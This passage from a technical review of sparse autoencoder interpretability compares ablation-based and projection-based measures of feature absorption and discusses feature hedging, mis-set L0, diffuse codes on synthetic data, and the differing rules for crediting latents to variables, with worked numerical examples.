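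All the thresholds come from manual inspection. The researchers describe each as a convenient value within a range that gives similar results:

| Threshold | Value used | Range that works about as well |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in F1 that counts as a split | 0.03 | 0.01 to 0.05 |
| Cosine of the absorbing latent with the probe | 0.025 | just above 0 to 0.05 |
| Lead over the next-largest ablation effect | 1.0 | 0.5 to 3.0 |

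They also tried a measure of the model's preference that compares the correct letter with the highest-scoring incorrect letter instead of the average of the incorrect letters. In layers 0 to 3, the absorption rates followed nearly the same curve under both measures, but were slightly lower with the average.

### Where absorption was common

The absorption rate was higher in dictionaries with a lower L0 and in wider ones. Both results fit the explanation from toy models, in which absorption reduces the number of active latents. That reduction helps more when training favors sparsity more strongly, and a wider dictionary has more room for latents that cover a single word. In the dictionaries with the most absorption, the mean rate over all letters was roughly a third.

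Raising L0 does not solve the problem. Chanin and colleagues found absorption even in latents with high recall, and the high-L0 dictionaries with the best recall have poor precision. They conclude that adjusting width and sparsity is not enough to remove absorption.

The rate showed no obvious trend across layers, but it differed widely between letters. The plots for single letters extend to about 0.2 for Z and about 0.8 for M. The letters with the highest rates also varied between dictionaries. A mean over 26 letters can therefore hide a letter whose main latent misses most of its words, so it is little help to someone who needs one particular variable.

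Some absorbing latents responded to more than one word. Chanin and colleagues describe one that responded to "assistance" and more weakly to "help", and had absorbed the first-letter features for both A and H. Another responded to words with a common prefix. They regard these cases as exceptions in the spelling task, but suspect that word-level latents dominate partly because such latents are the easiest to find.

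### What the rate leaves out

The absorption rate covers only layers 0 to 17 of Gemma-2-2B's 26. In the example prompt, the model gives its answer several tokens after "dog", so its attention heads (the components that move information between tokens) copy the first letter from "dog" to the position of the answer. Chanin and colleagues used activation patching, which swaps activations between two runs of the model to see which of them determine the answer, and found that this copying happened near layer 18 in their sample prompt. After that, switching off a latent at "dog" comes too late to affect the answer, so the procedure would report almost no absorption for any dictionary. The researchers believe that absorption continues in the later layers but that they can't prove its effect there. They suggest an alternative that needs no ablation and measures how much of the probe direction each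 latent supplies. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses a measure of this kind on SAEs for GPT-2.

The researchers think the rate is probably too low even in the layers it covers. It excludes partial absorption, which they saw in Gemma-2-2B in cases where switching off either the main latent or the absorbing latent affected the answer. It also counts a word only if one latent's effect leads the others by 1.0. If two latents together replace the main latent and each has an effect of 3, the word does not count.

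The procedure could also overcount absorption. It repeats only the first of the two ablations done on "short" and relies on the cosine threshold to show that the absorbing latent contains the letter's direction. That threshold is lenient, because Gemma-2-2B's activation vectors have 2,304 dimensions, and in a space of that size more than one random direction in ten has a cosine above 0.025 with a given probe. A latent that matters only because it identifies the word could therefore pass. Chance alone is unlikely to explain many of the counted cases, because most of the absorbing latents had a cosine between 0.05 and 0.15, and fewer than one random direction in a hundred reaches 0.05. But a cosine of that size does not prove that the letter component caused the effect, as the second ablation did for "short".

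## Do the two main measures of absorption agree?

The ablation-based rate doesn't work in late layers, and it needs a task that the model can answer in a single token. Karvonen and colleagues wanted their benchmark, SAEBench, to have a measure that works at every layer, so they replaced ablation with projection onto a probe direction, an alternative Chanin and colleagues had suggested. Both measures detect absorption in spelling, though at very different rates, but they give conflicting results for capitalisation.

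### A latent's share of the direction

Let $p$ be the probe direction for a letter and $x$ the activation vector for a word, so that $x \cdot p$ is the amount of the letter's direction in the model's activations. A latent with activation $h_i$ and decoder direction $d_i$ supplies the share

$$s_i = \frac{h_i \,(d_i \cdot p)}{x \cdot p}.$$

If $x \cdot p$ is 10, a latent that fires at 20 and has a cosine of 0.3 with the probe contributes $20 \times 0.3 = 6$, a share of 0.6. The calculation uses only the activations, the SAE and the probe, so it is much faster than ablation and doesn't require the model to answer a question.

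In the simplest version that Chanin and colleagues describe, a latent absorbs the letter if the main latents are silent and its own share exceeds a threshold $\tau_c$. They also suggest two ways to relax this. One adds up the shares of the $N$ largest contributors, which catches cases where several latents replace the main one together:

$$\sum_{n=1}^{N} s_n > \tau_c.$$

The other is the looser variant for partial absorption, in which the main latents' combined share may be as high as $\tau_m$ instead of zero. Chanin and colleagues did not sum over several latents in their measure because they saw no principled way to choose $N$.

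Karvonen and colleagues adopted both relaxations after inspecting cases by hand. They often found main latents that still fired weakly, and groups of latents that together compensated for them. In some SAEs, most cases of absorption involved one or both of these patterns, so the strict rule would have missed them.

### Fractional and full absorption

The SAEBench paper scores each word between 0 and 1. Let $M$ be the total share of the main latents and $A$ the total share of the absorbing latents. A word can receive a score above zero only if it meets three conditions:

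1. The probe classifies the word's first letter correctly.
2. The main latents supply less of the direction than the activation vector contains ($M < 1$).
3. The absorbing latents supply at least a minimum share ($A \geq \tau$).

Its score is then

$$\text{fractional absorption} = \frac{A}{A + M},$$

and every other word that the probe gets right scores 0. The benchmark averages these scores and reports one minus the average, so that higher is better.

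The full absorption score, by contrast, is a yes-or-no count of the words on which the main latents are inactive and one other latent supplies a large share. Dalili and Mahdavi, in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, report both scores for SAEs trained on GPT-2. They say they follow the benchmark's rule, but their thresholds differ from those in the SAEBench paper. Karvonen and colleagues used yet another version of the rule when they first released SAEBench in December 2024.

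| Version | Main latents | Latents that can absorb | Minimum share |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAEBench, December 2024 | Fail to classify the word | One, with a cosine of at least 0.025 | 0.4 |
| SAEBench paper, fractional | Supply less than the whole direction | All others with a positive share | 0 |
| GPT-2 comparison, fractional | Supply less than the whole direction | Up to three, each with a cosine of at least 0.1 | 0.4 |
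| GPT-2 comparison, full | All silent | One, with a cosine of at least 0.025 | 0.4 |

These choices can change the verdict on a word completely, as some invented cases show:

| What supplies the letter's direction | SAEBench paper, fractional | GPT-2 comparison, fractional | GPT-2 comparison, full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main latent 70%, thirty others 1% each | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Main latent silent, two others 30% each (cosine 0.12) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
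| Main latent silent, one other 60% (cosine 0.05) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Main latent silent, all others 5% in total | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The last case shows a weakness in the settings that the SAEBench paper lists. The word counts as completely absorbed even though the dictionary has lost 95% of the direction, because the score divides by what the latents supply rather than by what the model's activations contain. Setting the minimum share to 0.4 prevents this.

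With no minimum, chance also adds to the score. In Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions, half of all unrelated directions have a positive cosine with the probe, averaging about 0.017. If 80 unrelated latents fire equally strongly, the 40 or so with positive cosines together contribute 0.66 times the activation of a single latent. That is more than a main latent with a cosine of 0.52 would contribute at the same strength. The latents with negative cosines cancel this in the reconstruction, but the score leaves them out. But chance can't be the main influence on the published scores, because its contribution would grow with the number of active latents (L0), and Karvonen and colleagues found less absorption at higher L0.

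Real dictionaries also get very different fractional and full scores. For a published SAE trained on Mistral-7B, an open language model, Dalili and Mahdavi measured fractional absorption at 66.1% and full absorption at 17.0%, so much of the absorption must have been partial or shared. In one of their GPT-2 comparisons, TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of the largest activations, had a higher full score (22.0%) than fractional score (11.6%). The different cosine limits can explain this, since a latent with a cosine of 0.05 can count towards the full score but not the fractional one. When L0 rose from 60 to 240, the fractional score for these SAEs rose to 23.1% while the full score fell to 17.8%. A claim that absorption rose or fell is therefore hard to interpret unless it specifies which score was used.

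### Carrying a direction and using it

Projection shows which latents in the dictionary contain a direction, but not whether later layers of the model use that direction from a given latent. Ablation tests whether they do, though only for one task and one form of prompt.

*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) compared the effect that a probe implied for a latent with the effect of removing the latent, in GPT-2, two Gemma models and Llama-3.1-8B. Where the two had the same sign, the probe overstated the effect by a median factor of about 7.5 to 11. The probe could also understate effects, because in 213 of the 548 cases where setting a latent to zero had a non-negligible effect, the latent never fired at the final position, the only one the probe read. The overstatement factors don't carry over to absorption scores, which use first-letter probes that read the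 word itself. But the results do show that a latent's contribution to a probe's direction is a poor predictor of the size of its causal effect.

An ablation result of zero can also be misleading. In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) removed the direction a probe had found, then trained a new probe on what remained. The new probe recovered the original accuracy in every case tested, so the ablation had not removed the variable. Jiang then removed one direction after another and compared the damage with that from removing random subspaces of the same size. In this test, representations that had looked irrelevant accounted for most of the task performance. Jiang also found that, in the pretrained models studied, the layer where a variable was easiest to read was never the layer where deleting it did the most damage.

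Jiang worked with probe directions, not SAE latents, but switching off one latent can likewise leave a variable intact. Other latents may carry it, and so may the reconstruction error, which the ablation experiments add back. The rule that one latent must clearly lead the others also produces zeros when several latents share a variable. A zero therefore means only that no single latent stood out, and the model may still use the variable.

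### A test on capitalisation

In *Does the standard SAE feature-absorption metric over-report?*, Jakub Dvořák (2026) ran both measures on Gemma Scope dictionaries using a property other than spelling. The property was whether a token is capitalised, which, like its first letter, is easy to label with certainty.

Dvořák began by repeating the first-letter measurement on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, in dictionaries with about 16,000 latents. The absorption rate averaged 0.032 and fell from 0.127 at an L0 of 22 to 0.010 at an L0 of 445. The curve had the same shape as the one SAEBench published for JumpReLU SAEs, but the rates were about a third as high. Dvořák attributes the difference to better training of the Gemma Scope SAEs.

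The same measurement on last letters gave a similar curve, with higher rates than for first letters at medium and high L0. Absorption is therefore not specific to the beginnings of words, though both tests involve only spelling.

The two measures disagreed on capitalisation. The projection measure flags a token when a single latent other than the main one dominates the contributions to the capitalisation direction. It flagged tokens at a rate of 0.12, compared with 0.03 for random directions. The ablation measure found no absorption in any of the 727 candidate tokens on Gemma-2-2B or the 273 on Gemma-2-9B.

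The projection result is weak. It comes from 130 tokens, and its 95% confidence interval, 0.077 to 0.191, slightly overlaps the interval for random directions, 0.014 to 0.081. The same measure gave 0.53 on spelling. The zeros are more certain. Dvořák puts the upper limit on the true rate for the 9B model at about 0.011.

Dvořák also checked three ordinary explanations for the zeros:

- The model might be unable to do the task. But Gemma-2-9B answered the capitalisation question correctly 91% of the time.
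- Ablation might have no effect at the chosen layer. But at the same layer and L0 of the 9B model, it found absorption in spelling at a rate of 0.045.
- The model might still be too inaccurate for ablation to detect absorption. Dvořák lowered first-letter accuracy to about 90% by changing the number of solved examples and corrupting some of them. Spelling still showed absorption at rates of roughly 0.017 to 0.035.

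At the lowest of those rates, we would expect between four and five cases among 273 tokens, and the probability of finding none would be about 1%. If capitalisation is absorbed as often as spelling, the zeros are therefore unlikely to be due to chance.

The ablation measure partly reflects how well the prompt gets the model to do the task. In the accuracy experiments, the dictionary stayed the same, but absorption measured by ablation rose from 0.011 to 0.030 as first-letter accuracy rose from 0.53 to 0.97. The projection measure stayed near 0.60. This weakness of the ablation measure is especially a problem when comparing language models, since they may differ in spelling ability.

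Dvořák concludes that projection over-reports absorption relative to ablation on this property, but explicitly does not claim a general split between what a model represents and what it uses. The suggested explanation is that capitalisation is common and correlated with much else, so an SAE may spread it over several latents. One latent could then rank first by projection partly because of geometry, without the model relying on it as a substitute. This would also make the ablation zeros weaker evidence about what the model uses, because the ablation rule requires one latent to lead clearly, which is unlikely when a property is spread over several.

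The evidence outside spelling effectively covers only one property. Dvořák also tried all-capitals tokens and common suffixes, but these had only 9 to 33 candidates each, and he treats them as anecdotes. All the results come from one family of models and one SAE design, and Dvořák hasn't shown a case where trusting the projection measure would lead to a wrong conclusion. He also tested for a single dominant latent, so the results don't directly measure the reliability of the fractional score, which adds up many contributions.

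### From letters to concept families

Dalili and Mahdavi tested absorption on meaning as well as spelling, using ten families of concepts with 4 to 16 members each: weekdays, months, countries, US cities, numbers, colours, directions, seasons, languages and animals. They took examples from ordinary text, trained a probe on GPT-2's activations to recognise membership of each family, and applied the projection thresholds from their letter test.

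They found more absorption in families than in first letters. In dictionaries with 24,576 latents and an L0 of 120, fractional absorption for three standard SAE designs was 46% to 55% on families and 22% to 38% on first letters. Some of this may be splitting. If a family has 16 equally common members, each with its own perfect latent, and the search for main latents stops at ten, as it does in the letter test, the other six members could count as fully absorbed. The measured rate would then be 37.5%, even though the family had split cleanly into latents that are easy to name.

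Absorption on letters did not reliably predict absorption on families. Dalili and Mahdavi compared the three standard designs (TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka) at three widths and three values of L0. In Matryoshka, nested subsets of the dictionary each have to reconstruct the activations on their own. In five of the nine settings, the design with the least fractional absorption on letters also had the least on families. In the other four, Matryoshka had the most absorption on letters and the least on families. Some of these differences are uncertain because the family scores varied widely between training runs. TopK's score of 52.7%, for example, had a standard deviation of 18 percentage points over three runs.

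The two tests agreed better about sparsity. Fractional absorption was higher at an L0 of 240 than at 60 for both letters and families, across all three designs and all three widths. But researchers found the opposite for letters in Gemma Scope. The reason is unclear because the studies used different language models, SAE designs and scores. For now, even a result about first letters may not hold for another model.

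The tests also disagree on Dalili and Mahdavi's own design, SASA, which replaces single latents with groups that switch on together, so that one group can cover a whole family. At a width of 12,288 and an L0 of 30, reducing the group size from six to two lowered absorption on letters from 14.9% to 7.7% but raised it on families from 7.9% to 19.3%. Part of this difference may come from the scoring, since the letter test scores single latents and the family test scores whole groups.

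Extending these tests further requires labels for each new variable, and researchers have tried to reduce what the tests require. Zhang and colleagues drop the probe and instead treat each letter as a parent concept and two-letter prefixes such as "st" as its children. They count a token as absorbed if a latent for a child fires and no latent for the parent does. In one case, this happened on 35% of a letter's tokens. The method needs labels for the children as well as the parent, and it doesn't check whether the child's latent carries the parent's direction.

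Without labels, firing patterns can be misleading. *Tree SAE* describes a latent for times such as "today" and "morning" that also fires weakly on words like "Republican" and "Democrat", so a rule based only on which latents fire together makes a latent for those political words its child. *Looking for feature absorption automatically* proposes searching without labels for latents that have similar causal effects but never fire on the same token. It reports that the method doesn't work in practice.

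### What to do with a silent main latent

SAEBench treats absorption as a fault, so it lowers a dictionary's score for a word whose letter has moved to another latent. But if the rule includes a minimum share, a word whose letter has disappeared from the dictionary altogether gets an absorption score of 0, the best possible, so a dictionary can do well on absorption by losing the letter. Something similar affected the first SAEBench results, in which ReLU SAEs appeared to have little absorption. Karvonen and colleagues later attributed this to a high share of dead latents, which never fire. After improving the training, they found the most absorption in ReLU SAEs. An absorption score should therefore be reported with the main latent's recall.

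If the aim is to learn whether the dictionary still carries a variable, the two measures support different treatments of a miss. When one latent clearly leads in the ablation test and contains the probe's direction, an evaluator has good grounds to excuse the miss, because the variable is present and the model very probably uses it through that latent. When projection finds a substantial share of the probe's direction in other latents but ablation finds no leader, the evaluator should report the miss separately, because the dictionary carries the direction but nobody has shown that the model uses it there. The same applies to every case that projection finds in late layers, where ablation no longer works. When neither measure finds a substitute, the miss should count, unless a probe on all the latents can still recover the variable from many small contributions.

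Suppose a main latent fires on 70 of 100 S-words. Of the other 30, ablation and projection both identify a substitute for 5, projection alone identifies one for 10, and neither identifies one for 15. The main latent's recall is 0.70, which is the figure that matters to someone using it alone as a detector. Other latents in the dictionary carry the letter's direction for 15 of the missed words, and the model demonstrably uses the letter information for at least 5 of those. Coverage is 0.75 by ablation alone and 0.85 by projection alone, so reporting the 10 disputed words separately shows how much the result depends on the choice of measure.

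## Which misses have other causes?

When neither measure finds a substitute for a silent main latent, absorption is an unlikely explanation. Experiments on artificial data show that a dictionary can also miss variables because it has too few latents or the wrong L0. Some dictionaries match almost none of the variables even when both settings look right.

### Too few latents

In absorption, both concepts have a latent. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) examined what happens when two concepts have only one latent between them. They trained an SAE with a single latent on data with two features at right angles. The first occurred in 25% of inputs and the second in 5%, always alongside the first. Ideally, the latent would have pointed along the first feature alone, but it also contained the second at about a quarter of the strength. They call this mixing feature hedging.

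A short calculation gives the same figure. Suppose the latent points along $f_1 + c f_2$ and fires as strongly as reconstruction requires. The expected squared error is then

$$\frac{0.20\,c^2 + 0.05\,(1-c)^2}{1+c^2}.$$

The error is 0.050 for a pure latent ($c = 0$) and falls to a minimum of 0.038 at $c \approx 0.24$. A stronger sparsity penalty does not help, because the second feature never occurs alone, so including it doesn't make the latent fire more often.

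Hedging doesn't require a hierarchy. When the second feature occurred 20% of the time when the first was present and 10% of the time when it was absent, the latent still mixed in the second feature unless the sparsity penalty was high. Swapping the two percentages gave the latent a negative component of the second feature, whatever the penalty. An SAE with two latents learned both features perfectly in each case, so the lack of a second latent had caused the mixing.

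| | Absorption | Hedging |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Sparsity | Reconstruction error |
| Latent for the other variable | Yes | No |
| Main latent's encoder | Subtracts the child | Adds the other variable, or subtracts it if the correlation is negative |
| Main latent's decoder | Correct | Mixed in the same way as the encoder |
| Effect of a wider dictionary | More absorption | Less hedging |

A hedged latent and an absorbed parent latent can have nearly the same F1. In the positively correlated case, the second feature occurs without the first in 7.5% of inputs. If the hedged latent fires on all of those inputs, its recall for the first feature is 1 and its precision is 0.77, for an F1 of 0.87. The absorbed parent in the earlier toy case had a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.8, for an F1 of 0.89. The hedged latent would also have an F1 of 0.56 for the second feature, which has no latent of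 its own.

To measure hedging in language models, Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to a trained SAE and continued training. If an old latent had mixed in a feature that now has its own latent, the old decoder direction should lose that component. Absorption would change the old latent's encoder but not its decoder. They subtracted the change expected along random directions and trained an unextended copy on the same text for comparison. Hedging was far more severe in dictionaries with 4,096 latents or fewer, but still occurred at 65,536, the largest width they tried. In one case, a new latent responded to style sheets in web pages, and the old latent whose decoder lost the most of the new latent's direction responded to "rel", an HTML attribute used mainly to link style sheets.

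Making a dictionary narrower to reduce absorption therefore risks more hedging. The two errors can cancel because they change the parent's encoder in opposite directions, so an SAE with a low absorption score may still be hedging. The researchers made the errors roughly cancel in a toy Matryoshka SAE by adjusting how much its smallest nested dictionary counted towards the loss. When the child concepts had different frequencies, no single setting worked for all of them.

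But hedging can affect the decoder more than the encoder. *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs* describes a dictionary that Anthropic's model Claude developed with light human guidance on the SynthSAEBench data, using 4,096 latents for 16,384 features. Its latents reached an F1 of 0.97, as high as a probe trained with labels, but their decoder directions had a mean cosine of only 0.84 with the true ones. Even a decoder trained on the true activations reached only about 0.87. Better directions are possible at that width, since *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) uses a control dictionary made of the first 4,096 true directions. Presumably the trained decoder lowered its error by mixing in features that had no latent. This would count as a partial miss in a score based on directions but would barely affect one based on firings.

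### The wrong L0

A dictionary with enough latents will also mix features if too few of them can fire at once. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, built data from five features, with an average of two present at a time. An SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five. They then started another SAE from the correct solution but set its L0 to 1.8. Training moved it away from that solution, and the latents for four of the features took on part of the fifth feature, which was correlated with the other four.

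Reconstruction error is again the reason. When a feature is present but its latent can't fire within the limit, another active latent can recover part of the feature by including its direction. In a larger test with 50 features and a true L0 of 11, the trained dictionary had a mean squared error of 2.73 at an L0 of 5, while the correct dictionary had an error of 4.88 at the same L0. Comparing dictionaries by reconstruction at a fixed L0 would therefore have favoured the wrong one. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also prove, for features at right angles and an encoder tied to the decoder, that the correct dictionary is not even a local minimum when some inputs contain more features than can fire.

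An L0 that is too high does less damage than one that is too low. In the larger test, many latents were still correct at an L0 of 18, but every latent was mixed at an L0 of 5. Lowering L0 to the right value during training led to the correct features, but raising it from a value that was too low left many of them wrong.

For layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, the researchers estimate that L0 should be about 200 to 250, and they found that most open SAEs have an L0 below 100. The estimate agrees with the L0 at which probes that could use 16 latents scored best, and these probes lose little when a variable is split. In the first-letter experiments, F1 peaked at a lower L0, between 25 and 100, but those scores came from single latents. One L0 may not suit every latent, since some appeared cleaner at an L0 of 750 than at 200 and others appeared more mixed.

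The average absolute cosine between pairs of latents' decoder directions can help check L0 without labels. It rises when many latents have mixed in the same feature, because their directions become more alike. This average was lowest at the true L0 in the toy data but nearly flat over a wide range in one Gemma layer, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend it mainly for ruling out clearly wrong values. The check also requires training several dictionaries with different L0s. Adjusting L0 can't make up for missing latents. With 25 latents for the 50 features, some hedging remained even at the best L0.

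### A synthetic test with few matches

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) removed the obvious sources of feature splitting and absorption. They built activations from 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and gave each SAE 3,200 latents and an L0 of 20, the true average number of active features. The features occurred independently, so there was no hierarchy to encourage absorption.

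In one version of the data, feature frequencies ranged from about 1 in 16 inputs to about 1 in 300,000. Four SAE designs each explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features, while BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered only 7% to 9%. In the other version, every feature occurred in 1 of every 160 inputs. TopK recovered 99.9% of the features, while BatchTopK recovered 3 of the 3,200 and still explained about two-thirds of the variance.

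Whether splitting could explain the shortfall depends on the matching rule. Korznikov and colleagues gave each true feature the score

$$\text{recovery}(f_i) = \max_j \cos(f_i, d_j),$$

where $d_j$ is the decoder direction of latent $j$, and they cite 0.8 as the cut-off for a match. Several features may share a latent. If a feature has two latents that both point roughly its way, the better one earns full credit, so splitting lowers the score only if every piece points more than 37 degrees away. An absorbed parent would also pass, since its decoder direction stays correct.

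A latent that represented two equally strong features at right angles would fail to match either, because its cosine with each would be only 0.71. But in the equal-frequency data, any two features occur together in only about 1 input in 25,600, so such a latent would seldom be useful. Splitting and absorption are therefore unlikely to explain most of the shortfall, although the study did not check whether groups of latents together represented the missing features.

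Rarity explains some of the misses. When feature frequencies varied, almost all the matched features were among the most common. The most common 7% to 9% of features account for 50% to 59% of all firings, which helps explain how a dictionary can reconstruct well and miss nearly everything else. But rarity can't be the whole explanation, because three of the four designs did even worse when all features were equally common. Korznikov and colleagues attribute TopK's success to its fixed limit on active latents per input, but suspect the advantage is specific to such simplified data.

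### Diffuse codes

Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, studied when an SAE recovers hierarchical features and when it merges them. The data had 256 features, in 128 pairs, in 64 dimensions. In a chosen share of the pairs, one feature could occur only alongside the other. Plascencia trained 200 SAEs with an ordinary sparsity penalty, 20 in each of ten settings, and counted a feature as matched if it had its own latent with a cosine similarity of at least 0.95.

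No SAE recovered all the features, and no latent met the study's definition of a merger. Only 215 of 51,200 possible matches (0.42%) occurred. Yet the reconstructions were almost perfect. Even in the worst setting, the average error was around 0.1% of the error from always predicting zero.

The strict cut-off is not the main reason for the low count. In a typical run, the median feature's closest latent had a cosine between 0.47 and 0.73, so it would also have failed the 0.8 cut-off. The best of 256 random directions in this space would typically reach only about 0.34, so the dictionaries had learned something about the features, but they seldom learned the directions accurately.

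Splitting occurred in 5 of the 20 runs with 512 latents and in none with 256. Plascencia counts a feature as split only when two latents each have a cosine of at least 0.95 with it. Such near-duplicates can't cause a miss, because one of them still counts as the match. The definition also leaves out features divided into pieces that point in different directions. Absorption is not a good explanation either, since there were almost no matches even in the setting without hierarchy.

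The SAEs learned a diffuse code, in which many latents fire on every input and few resemble a true feature. An average of 75 to 123 of the 256 latents were active on each input, although only four to eight features were present. In a 64-dimensional space, that many active latents can reconstruct an input from almost any set of directions, so good reconstruction is weak evidence that the directions are right.

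Pooling a few of these latents may not recover a feature. Most features in the study occurred in about 3% of inputs, while the average latent fired on at least 23%. Even if such a latent fired on every positive case, its precision could be no higher than 0.13 and its F1 no higher than 0.24. Counting a match when any latent in the pool fires can only lower those limits. A probe that weighs how strongly each latent fires could do better, but five latents span only five of the 64 dimensions. With 64 latents in independent directions, the pool spans the whole space and could match any direction, including one that represents nothing. Plascencia did not test pooled matches, so this reasoning is unconfirmed.

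Longer training barely helped. In the best-aligned setting with 256 latents, doubling the number of updates raised the median cosine from 0.727 to 0.729. Another 3,300 SAEs, trained with a more common optimisation method across all 165 planned settings, showed no full recovery and no mergers, although a third of them had only 128 latents, too few to recover everything.

The study used one basic SAE design and one random set of feature directions, so it does not show how common diffuse codes are elsewhere. Its SAEs also had more active latents than the space has dimensions, whereas the Gemma Scope dictionaries in the spelling experiments have an L0 far below the model's 2,304 dimensions. That rules out a code as dense as Plascencia's, but a variable could still be spread over dozens of latents.

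### Finding the cause of a miss

Four questions narrow down the cause, and the order matters because each test is hard to interpret without the one before it.

1. Can a probe read the variable from the model's activations? If it can't, the miss is no evidence against the dictionary. If it can, the model is not the cause.
2. Does the reconstruction keep the variable? The evaluator can run the same probe on the reconstructed activations. If it fails, splitting and absorption can't be the whole explanation, because in both the latents together still supply the variable's direction. If it succeeds, the dictionary has not lost the variable.
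3. Do a few latents carry it? A jump in F1 with a second or third latent, as for the letter L, suggests a split. Without a jump, a split into a few large pieces is unlikely, but absorption, mixing and a diffuse code remain possible.
4. Does one specific latent replace the main one on the missed cases? A clear replacement points to absorption and rules out a purely diffuse code for those cases. Without one, the variable may still be present in several latents or in a diffuse code.

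Overall explained variance can't answer the second question, as the synthetic tests show. The probe has to target the variable itself. Success on the reconstruction also guarantees that a linear readout of the full set of latents exists, because for any probe direction $w$,

$$w \cdot \hat{x} = (W_D^{\top} w) \cdot h + w \cdot b_D.$$

If the probe fails on the reconstruction, the latents may still contain information about the variable that the decoder fails to put back. It is therefore worth training a new probe on the latents before concluding that the variable is gone. For the third question, the evaluator should run the same search on an untrained dictionary, because a large set of latents will contain some matches by chance.

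Hedging and a low L0 can affect a latent regardless of the answers to the last two questions. Warning signs include low precision and a decoder direction that includes a correlated variable with no latent of its own. Retraining can help separate the causes. If widening the dictionary at a suitable L0 reduces the mixing, the original dictionary probably had too few latents. If raising L0 at the same width reduces it, the original L0 was probably too low.

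## Which rules for giving credit are in use, and what does each reward?

A credit rule determines which latents may count towards a variable and how their match is scored. Different rules can rank the same dictionaries in opposite orders. In an invented example, a researcher has four dictionaries of 50 latents and tests each dictionary on 1,000 tokens, 100 of which start with L.

| Dictionary | Latents that fire on L-words |
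|---|---|
| A | One latent with 80 hits and 10 false alarms |
| B | Two latents without false alarms, covering 60 and 40 tokens |
| C | A main latent covering 70 tokens and ten word latents covering 3 each, all without false alarms |
| D | 50 word latents covering 2 tokens each, without false alarms |

A has a single imperfect latent, B splits the variable cleanly, C shows absorption, and D has no general latent. No token activates more than one of the listed latents, and the remaining latents in A, B and C never activate on L-words.

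### Rules that match one latent to one variable

Let $s(v,i)$ be any measure of how well latent $i$ matches variable $v$, such as F1, a correlation or a cosine. The simplest rule gives each variable its best latent:

$$\text{score}(v) = \max_i s(v,i).$$

F1 can be written as $2TP/(2TP+FP+FN)$, so the best latent in each dictionary scores

$$\text{A: } \frac{160}{160+10+20} = 0.842, \qquad \text{B: } \frac{120}{120+40} = 0.750,$$

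$$\text{C: } \frac{140}{140+30} = 0.824, \qquad \text{D: } \frac{4}{4+98} = 0.039.$$

This rule favours dictionaries that concentrate a variable in one latent. It ranks A first despite its errors, and B third even though B's two latents together make no errors. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) use it as a baseline in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, where they match latents from image models to human annotations. They call the rule one-to-one, but the same latent can be the best match for several variables.

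The reverse rule gives each latent its best variable:

$$\text{score}(i) = \max_v s(v,i).$$

If L is the only reference variable and the average covers the latents that fire on L-words, A scores 0.842, B 0.661, C 0.128 and D 0.039. C's score drops the most because each of its ten word latents now counts as much as the main latent. The rule rewards dictionaries in which every latent tracks some reference variable.

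Chanin and Garriga-Alonso use a mixed version in SynthSAEBench. They match each latent to the variable closest to its decoder direction, then compute F1 from firings. This can lower an absorbing latent's score. In the toy case of full absorption, the child latent's decoder direction was equally close to parent and child. The same latent gets an F1 of 1 if the tie goes to the child, but 0.33 if it goes to the parent, because the parent occurred five times as often as the child and recall drops to 0.2.

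They also report uniqueness, the number of different variables that appear as a best match, divided by the number of latents. It falls when latents share a best match. In the benchmark's published results at an L0 of 25, uniqueness was 0.98 for BatchTopK SAEs and 0.90 for SAEs with an ordinary sparsity penalty. Few latents therefore shared a best match, at least in dictionaries with a quarter as many latents as there were true features.

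A third rule makes the matching exclusive, so that no latent can serve two variables. Among all such pairings, it chooses the one with the highest total score,

$$\max_{\text{pairings}} \sum_{(v,i)} s(v,i),$$

which a standard method called the Hungarian algorithm finds efficiently. Suppose two latents match two variables as follows:

| | Latent 1 | Latent 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Variable 1 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
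| Variable 2 | 0.8 | 0.1 |

Without exclusivity, latent 1 is the best match for both variables, and the mean score is 0.85. With exclusivity, the best pairing matches variable 1 to latent 2 and variable 2 to latent 1, because 0.7 + 0.8 is more than 0.9 + 0.1. The mean falls to 0.75, and variable 1 scores 0.7 even though latent 1 matches it at 0.9. An exclusive score for a single variable therefore depends on which other variables are on the list.

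Exclusive rules reflect the view that a latent that mixes two concepts shouldn't be credited twice. Zhang and colleagues' definition of a latent with a single meaning requires that different concepts never share a latent. But some sharing is reasonable. Klotz and colleagues point out that the bird attributes "yellow head", "yellow crown" and "yellow throat" may all use a latent for yellow, each in combination with other latents. An exclusive rule would credit that latent to only one of the three attributes.

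Exclusive matching also does not adjust for splitting. When L is the only reference variable, it gives the four dictionaries the same F1 scores as the best-latent rule.

### Different scores called MCC

The abbreviation MCC stands for "mean correlation coefficient", but researchers use it for different rules. In SynthSAEBench, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso compare decoder directions $d_i$ with the true feature directions $f_v$ and match them exclusively. With $m$ latents and $n$ variables,

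$$\text{MCC} = \frac{1}{\min(m,n)} \sum_{(v,i)\,\in\,\text{pairing}} |d_i \cdot f_v|.$$

This is a mean cosine, and it involves no correlation between activations.

Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, compare activations with labels and allow a latent to match several concepts. For each concept, they find the latent whose activation $h_i$ has the strongest correlation with the label $y_v$ on training data, then measure that correlation again on test data:

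$$i(v) = \arg\max_i |\rho_{\text{train}}(h_i, y_v)|, \qquad \text{MCC} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_v \rho_{\text{test}}(h_{i(v)}, y_v).$$

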